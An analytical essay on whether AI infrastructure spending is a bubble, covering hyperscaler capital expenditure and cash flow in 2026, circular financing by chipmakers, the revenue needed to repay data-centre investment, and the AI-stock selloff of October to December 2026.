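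Roman and Bertolotti see similar mechanisms in the AI winter of the 1980s. They point to heavy investment in expert systems, research concentrated in a few companies and laboratories, and dependence on a single approach, programming with explicit symbols and rules. They accept that the winter also had intellectual causes. But they did not fit the model to funding data from the 1980s, so the comparison is an untested analogy. The model also doesn't represent officials like Jack Schwartz, who cut DARPA's AI budget because he doubted the field's ideas.

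The model fits the telecommunications bust only loosely. It leaves out prices, debts and forecasts, which caused most of the damage to carriers. In the model, actual demand crashes while potential demand keeps growing, but internet traffic never crashed.

The model also cannot predict what will happen to AI. Roman and Bertolotti chose its numbers to illustrate typical behaviour, not to match any real industry, and compared its chaotic cycles by eye with sales of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible. Nobody can therefore say what AI's real *α* is or how many years a cycle would last. Their advice to spread knowledge between technologies is also hard to reconcile with their finding that faster diffusion can cause boom and bust. They conclude that another AI winter is "not inevitable but remains structurally plausible", and the model could not support a much stronger claim.

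### Fibre lasts longer than chips

If capacity and demand roughly matched in 1997, demand could have grown another 125-fold before it filled the network of 2001. At one doubling a year, that would take about seven years. Fibre would still be usable by then, but an AI chip may stay profitable for only two to five years, according to The Business Times. Idle chips would lose most of their value before demand caught up, and a lender who seized them would have little to sell. But a glut of chips would also clear sooner. If chips last four years, about a quarter of the stock becomes obsolete each year, so a pause in buying would soon reduce supply and help prices recover.

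Much of the money for AI also comes from companies that are already profitable, which many of the new carriers were not. Profit alone is not enough protection, however. Lucent earned $4.8 billion in 1999, but its sales depended partly on customers spending borrowed money, some of it lent by Lucent. Microsoft and Alphabet are less exposed because most of their profits come from software, advertising and other established businesses. The heavily indebted neoclouds are closer to Winstar's position, and the suppliers that finance their own customers are closer to Lucent's.

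## The AI build-out and the market fall of late 2026

American carriers spent roughly $500 billion on their networks over several years in the late 1990s. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest hyperscalers, expect their capital expenditure to reach $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly for AI data centres and chips. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since the 1990s, so after adjusting for inflation, that one year of spending is almost three quarters of what the carriers spent in their whole boom.

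In October and November 2026, investors began to doubt that this spending would be profitable, and the shares of AI companies fell steeply. By early December, the four companies had not announced any large spending cuts.

### What the hyperscalers spend

*Free cash flow* is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on long-lived assets. A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. The plans and spending in the table come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The free cash flow figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

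| $ billion | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Spent, July to September | Free cash flow, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 170 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so their 2026 plans are an increase of nearly 80%. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about −$45 billion a year later. One-off costs explain a little of the change. Alphabet paid a European fine of $5.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), and Meta had billions of dollars in legal settlements, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

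Amazon had its highest operating margin ever in the same quarter. Over twelve months its operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash, but it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, leaving a shortfall of $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). A company can report a profit while spending more cash than it brings in because accountants spread the cost of a server over its expected life, which Alphabet estimates at six years.

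Amazon told investors that it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither gave a figure. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend up to $1.163 trillion. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026) reports a forecast of about $1.3 trillion for the five largest from Colette Kress, the finance chief of Nvidia, though Nvidia sells them chips. SpaceX, which went public in June, plans to raise its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

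### Borrowed money and new shares

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but now they borrow heavily too. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, although it still held $265 billion in cash and securities. It plans to sell another $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion. From January, Meta will have a class of shares without votes, so it can raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control (*Meta-Aktie*, 2026).

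Capital expenditure leaves out some of what these companies owe. Meta has a 20% share in data centres in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and it will start renting them in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. These commitments stretch past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), and equal about two years of Alphabet's revenue. They give suppliers some protection but would make it hard for Alphabet to cut back quickly if demand fell short.

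Neoclouds depend much more on lenders. CNA (2026) reported that by 25 November, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so it rises when the price falls. A five-year bond that pays 9% interest would have to trade at about 72 cents on the dollar to yield 18%. CoreWeave still pays the original interest on its old bonds, but the high yield makes new loans more expensive, and it can't carry out its building plans without them.

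*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Stanford figure of $285.9 billion for private AI investment in US companies in 2025. A few companies receive much of such investment, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo did in February 2026. Quarterly totals depend on when a few huge deals close, so one low quarter would be weak evidence of a downturn.

OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*. The target was therefore roughly $62 billion. OpenAI may list its shares in 2027.

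Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each and raised $91 billion, according to The Standard (2026). At that price, it would have sold about 1.1 billion shares. Published totals for a share sale can differ by around 15%, because banks often have an option to sell that many extra shares and only some reports include them. Anthropic said it might still need to borrow.

### Circular financing today

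Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds that buy its chips. Such an investment can generate orders worth much more than it cost. In a hypothetical case, Nvidia puts $1 billion into a neocloud, lenders add $3 billion because Nvidia's support reassures them, and the neocloud spends all $4 billion on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records $4 billion of sales and has risked $1 billion. If the neocloud fails, Nvidia loses its stake and a customer, and the lenders are left with used chips. In Nvidia's latest quarter, AI cloud providers and other companies outside the hyperscalers bought $47.5 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment it sold.

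The arrangement now extends beyond small customers. The AI chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's $95 billion sale of securities. Alphabet and Microsoft, which sell computing capacity to Anthropic, agreed in advance to buy shares in its listing.

These holdings also affect the investors' profits. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of gains on its stake in Anthropic, while an $8.7 billion loss on investments, including SpaceX, reduced Alphabet's profit a year later. A fall in the value of AI companies can therefore reduce the reported profits of the companies that fund them. The European Central Bank has warned that such links make AI debt harder for outsiders to assess.

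Circular financing does no harm if the final customers pay enough for the AI services. But if a chipmaker helped pay for an order of its own chips, analysts who count that order as proof of demand will overestimate demand.

### How much revenue the spending needs

A company that spends *C* on data centres needs enough revenue to recover the money and earn a return before the equipment wears out. If revenue is the same every year,

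yearly revenue = *C* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᴸ) / *m*

where *r* is the annual return that investors require, *L* is the life of the equipment in years, and *m* is the share of revenue left to pay for capital after electricity, staff and other running costs. Without *m*, this is the formula for the payments on a mortgage.

For $700 billion of spending, a 10% return, a five-year life and an *m* of 50%, the required revenue is about $370 billion a year. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

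| Assumption changed | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| None | $370 billion |
| Equipment lasts six years | $320 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $560 billion |
| 65% lasts three years and 35% lasts twenty | $420 billion |
| Investors require 18% | $450 billion |
| Only 30% of revenue is left for capital | $615 billion |
| Prices fall 30% a year | $625 billion in the first year |

The life of the chips is the most disputed input. Alphabet's six years is an accounting estimate, and newer chips can make an older one unprofitable while it still works. But only about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment. The rest goes on data centres, which last seven to forty years, so applying a three-year life to everything is too pessimistic. The fourth row is a better version of that case. Microsoft is more exposed to short chip lives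 because about 75% of its capital expenditure now goes on short-lived equipment, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！*.

Falling prices matter as much, because a data centre that is already full cannot make up for them by serving more customers. It has to earn most of its money early. If prices fell 65% a year, as bandwidth prices did after 2000, $700 billion of spending would need over $1 trillion of revenue in its first year.

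The assumption about running costs looks reasonable for the big cloud companies. After depreciation, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps 39% of its revenue as operating profit, and Google Cloud keeps 36%. The share before depreciation is higher and could easily be 50%. Younger companies with expensive debts and less bargaining power may keep much less.

Wang and Chen use a simpler condition, in which AI revenue must cover the year's share of the equipment's cost, the running costs, and a return on the capital invested. With the same inputs, the required revenue is $420 billion in the first year and falls in later years as the equipment wears out and the capital shrinks.

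Each year's spending also adds to the revenue needed. If the hyperscalers spent $700 billion every year on equipment that lasted five years, they would eventually need about $1.85 trillion of revenue a year to pay for it. OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion is less than a seventh of the annual revenue needed to pay for a single year's spending.

Amazon publishes enough for a rough check. About 65% of its third-quarter capital expenditure was for AWS. If that share applies to the whole year, AWS will spend about $143 billion in 2026 and will need about $75 billion a year of extra revenue on the original assumptions. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in 2027 from an annual rate of $184 billion, which would add about $74 billion. That would just about cover one year of building if the equipment lasts five years. If it lasts three, AWS would need $115 billion a year of extra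 revenue. Some of the new revenue will also come from ordinary cloud services largely unrelated to AI.

### From the October record to December

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, closes at a record |
| 29 October | Alphabet falls almost 13% |
| 30 October | Intel opens more than 25% down |
| 5 November | The Nasdaq falls more than 5% during the day |
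| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 20 November | The Nasdaq falls 5.28%, which wipes out its gains for the year |
| 25 November | The Nasdaq-100, an index of its largest companies, is briefly 20% below its record |
| 4 December | The Nasdaq falls 2.37% after a partial recovery |

Neoclouds fell first. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 38% in the month to 23 October, The Straits Times reported. Alphabet then reported that Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled, but that growth in search revenue had slowed from 17% to 12% in a single quarter. Alphabet's shares fell the next day, erasing about $500 billion of its value in the worst fall in its history, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Amazon's shares dropped about 7% after its results, while Microsoft's rose after it beat forecasts and kept its free cash flow positive.

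On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters approved local measures to restrict data centres. Two days later Nvidia fell as much as 9%, CoreWeave 12% and the chipmaker AMD 15%, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The Philadelphia chip index fell as much as 11.2% during the day.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned in mid-November. The board brought him back on 23 November, and Nvidia's shares rallied, but they fell 6% on the 24th and as much as 8.5% on the 25th.

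By 25 November, good results no longer lifted share prices. The server maker HPE raised its revenue forecast, and its shares still fell 16.3% in a day. Anthropic's shares traded as low as $73.85, 11% below the offer price. The chip index was more than 43% below its June peak. The price of insurance against a default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX or CoreWeave reached a record high.

Prices then recovered quickly. By 1 December Anthropic was at $110.76, a third above its offer price, and Nvidia was about 34% below its October peak, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Three days later the report on OpenAI's revenue brought another drop. Nvidia fell 7.8%, partly because of a separate report that it would file its quarterly accounts late, and Oracle fell 9.5% to its lowest price in more than three years, according to The Business Times'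 *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The Nasdaq closed that day up about 4% for the year.

### What reporters and analysts blamed

Debt is the explanation that best fits the order of events. Interest rates rose late in the summer, and the neoclouds, which had borrowed the most, were among the first to fall. Later, the hyperscalers' cash shortfalls spread the worry about debt beyond the neoclouds.

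Doubts about returns are closely related to the concern about debt, since debt is dangerous only if revenue falls short. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have signed up for Meta's personal agent, Muse, but it loses money because it uses so much computing power. Meta is counting on a more than tenfold improvement in efficiency within a year to make it profitable. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, has warned that returns could fall after the investment boom.

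The elections gave investors a new reason to sell, though the fall had begun a month earlier. Dan Ives, who had made optimistic forecasts for Tesla, now expects growth in the industry's capital expenditure to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He thinks at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States will be abandoned, according to Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS think about 30% of the capacity due in 2028 is at risk. Limits on building are bad for companies that sell chips or have borrowed to grow, but they could help the owners of finished data centres, because a shortage keeps prices up.

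Inflation rose in October, and on 25 November the Trump administration proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners. Both affect any company that borrows or imports equipment, so they cannot explain why AI companies did worse than others. AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported that most American shares rose on 4 December while AI shares fell. Nvidia's leadership crisis explains part of the fall in its shares from mid-November, but they had already dropped sharply by then.

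### Whether disappointing products caused the fall

None of these explanations is mainly about the gap between demonstrations and products. Investors worried that working products cost too much, or that voters would not let companies build more data centres. Alphabet's management has admitted that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua. Gemini has a billion users, so the problem is making money from a product people already use. Some investors also feared that AI would take customers away from Google's search business, which could happen only if AI products worked well.

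OpenAI's missed target is the closest fit to Marcus's argument. dpa-AFX's *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* reports that The Wall Street Journal attributed the miss largely to the weak debut of GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 Astra did better on benchmarks than on Epoch AI's real work, and many users complained that it misjudged what they wanted, so a gap between test scores and ordinary use may have reduced OpenAI's sales. Strong competition could have had the same effect.

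The news came on 4 December, two months after the market began to fall, so it cannot have caused most of the decline. But the reaction shows how a disappointing product can hurt other companies. Oracle fell 9.5%, and CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN each fell more than 11%, because their plans depend on AI developers such as OpenAI renting a lot of capacity. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers, rose 4.1%. Investors seem to have treated the shortfall as a problem for OpenAI and the companies that build for AI developers, rather than as evidence against AI models in general.

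### Whether funding has fallen

A funding downturn would show up in cancelled projects, failed attempts to raise money, bankruptcies or lower spending plans. There had been little of any of these by 4 December.

Data-centre cancellations had been forecast but had not happened. Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by the neoclouds Nebius, IREN and Nscale, but was not cancelling them. Anthropic had just raised $91 billion, during the worst two weeks of the fall. On 1 December Amazon set out to borrow $13 billion through bonds that lenders can exchange for shares, and the data-centre company Hut 8 signed a $7.2 billion lease with an AI developer. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were still trading. Shares in SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 14% in a day on fears that OpenAI might find it harder to raise money, but none of OpenAI's attempts to do so had failed.

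The four hyperscalers' combined spending plans for 2026 had barely changed between July and October, going from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering computing capacity it had ordered. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Nvidia forecast $130 billion of revenue for its next quarter, and Kress said on 1 December that its growth plans were intact.

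But the hyperscalers announced their plans in October, before most of the fall. They will next report results in early 2027, when Alphabet has promised to give details of its 2027 spending. A chief executive whose company's shares have dropped by a third may choose a lower figure. Companies usually take months to change their building plans after share prices fall, so it was too early in December to conclude that the fall had done no lasting damage.

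### How often steep price rises end in a crash

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) gives the best historical odds of a crash after a steep rise in an industry's share prices. It examined US share prices from 1926 to 2014 and found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them (53%), the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years.

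An industry that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points had about a 20% chance of a crash, and one that had beaten it by 150 points had about an 80% chance. Rapid trading, volatile prices and large sales of new shares also made a crash more likely.

However, average returns after these rises were not unusually low, because the industries that did not crash often kept rising. Even in the 21 that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before peaking about six months after the doubling. An investor who sold every industry that had doubled would have avoided the crashes but gained little overall.

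With only forty cases, the true chance of a crash could be anywhere from about 36% to 68% even if the cases were independent, and they were not, since several technology industries boomed together in the late 1990s. The study also measures share prices, which can crash without a funding downturn. By 25 November the chip index had fallen far enough from its June peak to count as a crash under the 40% rule, although Greenwood and colleagues used different indices. On 4 December the chip index was still up 32% for the year, and the chipmakers were still receiving record orders.

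### A bubble or a justified build-out

In financial economics, a *bubble* is the part of a price that expected future profits cannot justify. Nobody can observe those expectations directly, so people who agree on the price can still disagree about whether there is a bubble.

Those who think there is a bubble can point to the four hyperscalers, whose combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year while their spending kept growing. They are borrowing more to buy equipment with a short life, and they are counting on customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic that still need outside money. Chipmakers fund some of their own customers. Shares may also be more expensive than they look. In early December the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, traded at about 17 times expected earnings, its lowest ratio since 2023. But those earnings include Nvidia's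 profits from selling to the hyperscalers, and they will fall if the hyperscalers cut spending.

The case for the build-out is that customers are using the new capacity as soon as it opens. AWS grew 39.3% in the third quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years, and Google Cloud grew 103% while its operating profit more than tripled. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said Amazon was installing a chip about every 14 seconds and customers were "gobbling it up", according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). By contrast, carriers in 2001 were using only a low single-digit percentage of their fibre. The hyperscalers also have large profits from other businesses, so a few bad years would cost their shareholders money but would not bankrupt the companies.

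Full data centres are stronger evidence than growing revenue, because a company can inflate its revenue by investing in its customers, but a chip stays busy only if a customer uses it. They are still not conclusive, because an AI company that sells its services below cost will have plenty of users for as long as investors cover the losses. Hood and Jassy also speak for sellers, who have an interest in sounding confident.

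Wang and Chen divide the AI industry into layers and conclude that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". In May 2026, they thought actual revenue solidly supported the largest chip and cloud companies. They saw more signs of a bubble in the valuations of private AI developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. Their paper proposes statistical tests for bubbles but does not use them to settle the question, so its conclusion is a judgement based on other people's evidence.

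This judgement proved only partly right in the autumn. Neoclouds did fall furthest, but chipmakers fell almost as hard despite their revenue, and Anthropic was worth more in early December than at its listing. Wang and Chen had warned that chipmakers depend on a few large customers, who may order too much during a shortage and then stop. Which layer a company belongs to may matter less than they suggest when the same few companies pay for every layer.

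### What would cut off the money

Each source of money would stop under different conditions.

| Source | Position in early December 2026 | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and loans | Hyperscalers can borrow; CoreWeave's bonds yielded almost 18% in late November | Higher interest rates, or a default by a large neocloud |
| Hyperscalers' own cash | Negative at three of the four companies | A fall in advertising or cloud profits |
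| Share sales | Anthropic's shares trade above the offer price | A failed listing by OpenAI, or a much lower share price for the hyperscalers |
| Suppliers | Chipmakers are backing Meta's sale of securities | A drop in the chipmakers' own sales, or losses on customers they have funded |
| Venture capital | A few companies receive most of the money | A large developer raising money at a much lower valuation |
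| Government policy | Voters have approved limits on data centres; the Federal Reserve is expected to raise rates | Wide bans on building, or steep increases in interest rates |

The hyperscalers' cash matters most, because it pays for most of the building. Bank of America expects them to spend $1,163 billion in 2027 and fall $163 billion short, which implies that their operations will bring in about $1 trillion. If operations brought in 10% less, the shortfall would grow by about 60%, to $263 billion. They could still cover it for a while. Goldman Sachs expects them to borrow another $400 billion in 2027. At an illustrative interest rate of 6%, that would cost $24 billion a year, less than Amazon's operating profit in the third quarter alone. Slower growth in search advertising is therefore a greater threat to Alphabet's spending than the cost of its debt.

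A neocloud has no advertising business to fall back on. For each $1 billion of chips with a five-year life, it needs revenue of about $530 million a year if its investors accept a 10% return, or $640 million if they demand 18%. It may have already signed customer contracts at prices that assumed the lower return. The Federal Reserve's next interest-rate decision, on 9 December, therefore matters more to CoreWeave than to Microsoft.

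Limits on data centres leave companies with money but fewer places to spend it. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said after the elections that every hyperscaler was considering building outside the United States. Spending that moves abroad would still count as funding for AI, although American construction and power companies would lose work.

The sources also depend on each other. Microsoft has a contract worth nearly $20 billion with Nebius and is a major customer of CoreWeave. If lenders stopped funding neoclouds, Microsoft would have to wait for the computing capacity it had ordered or pay for more of its own, and Nvidia would lose orders that it had helped to finance.
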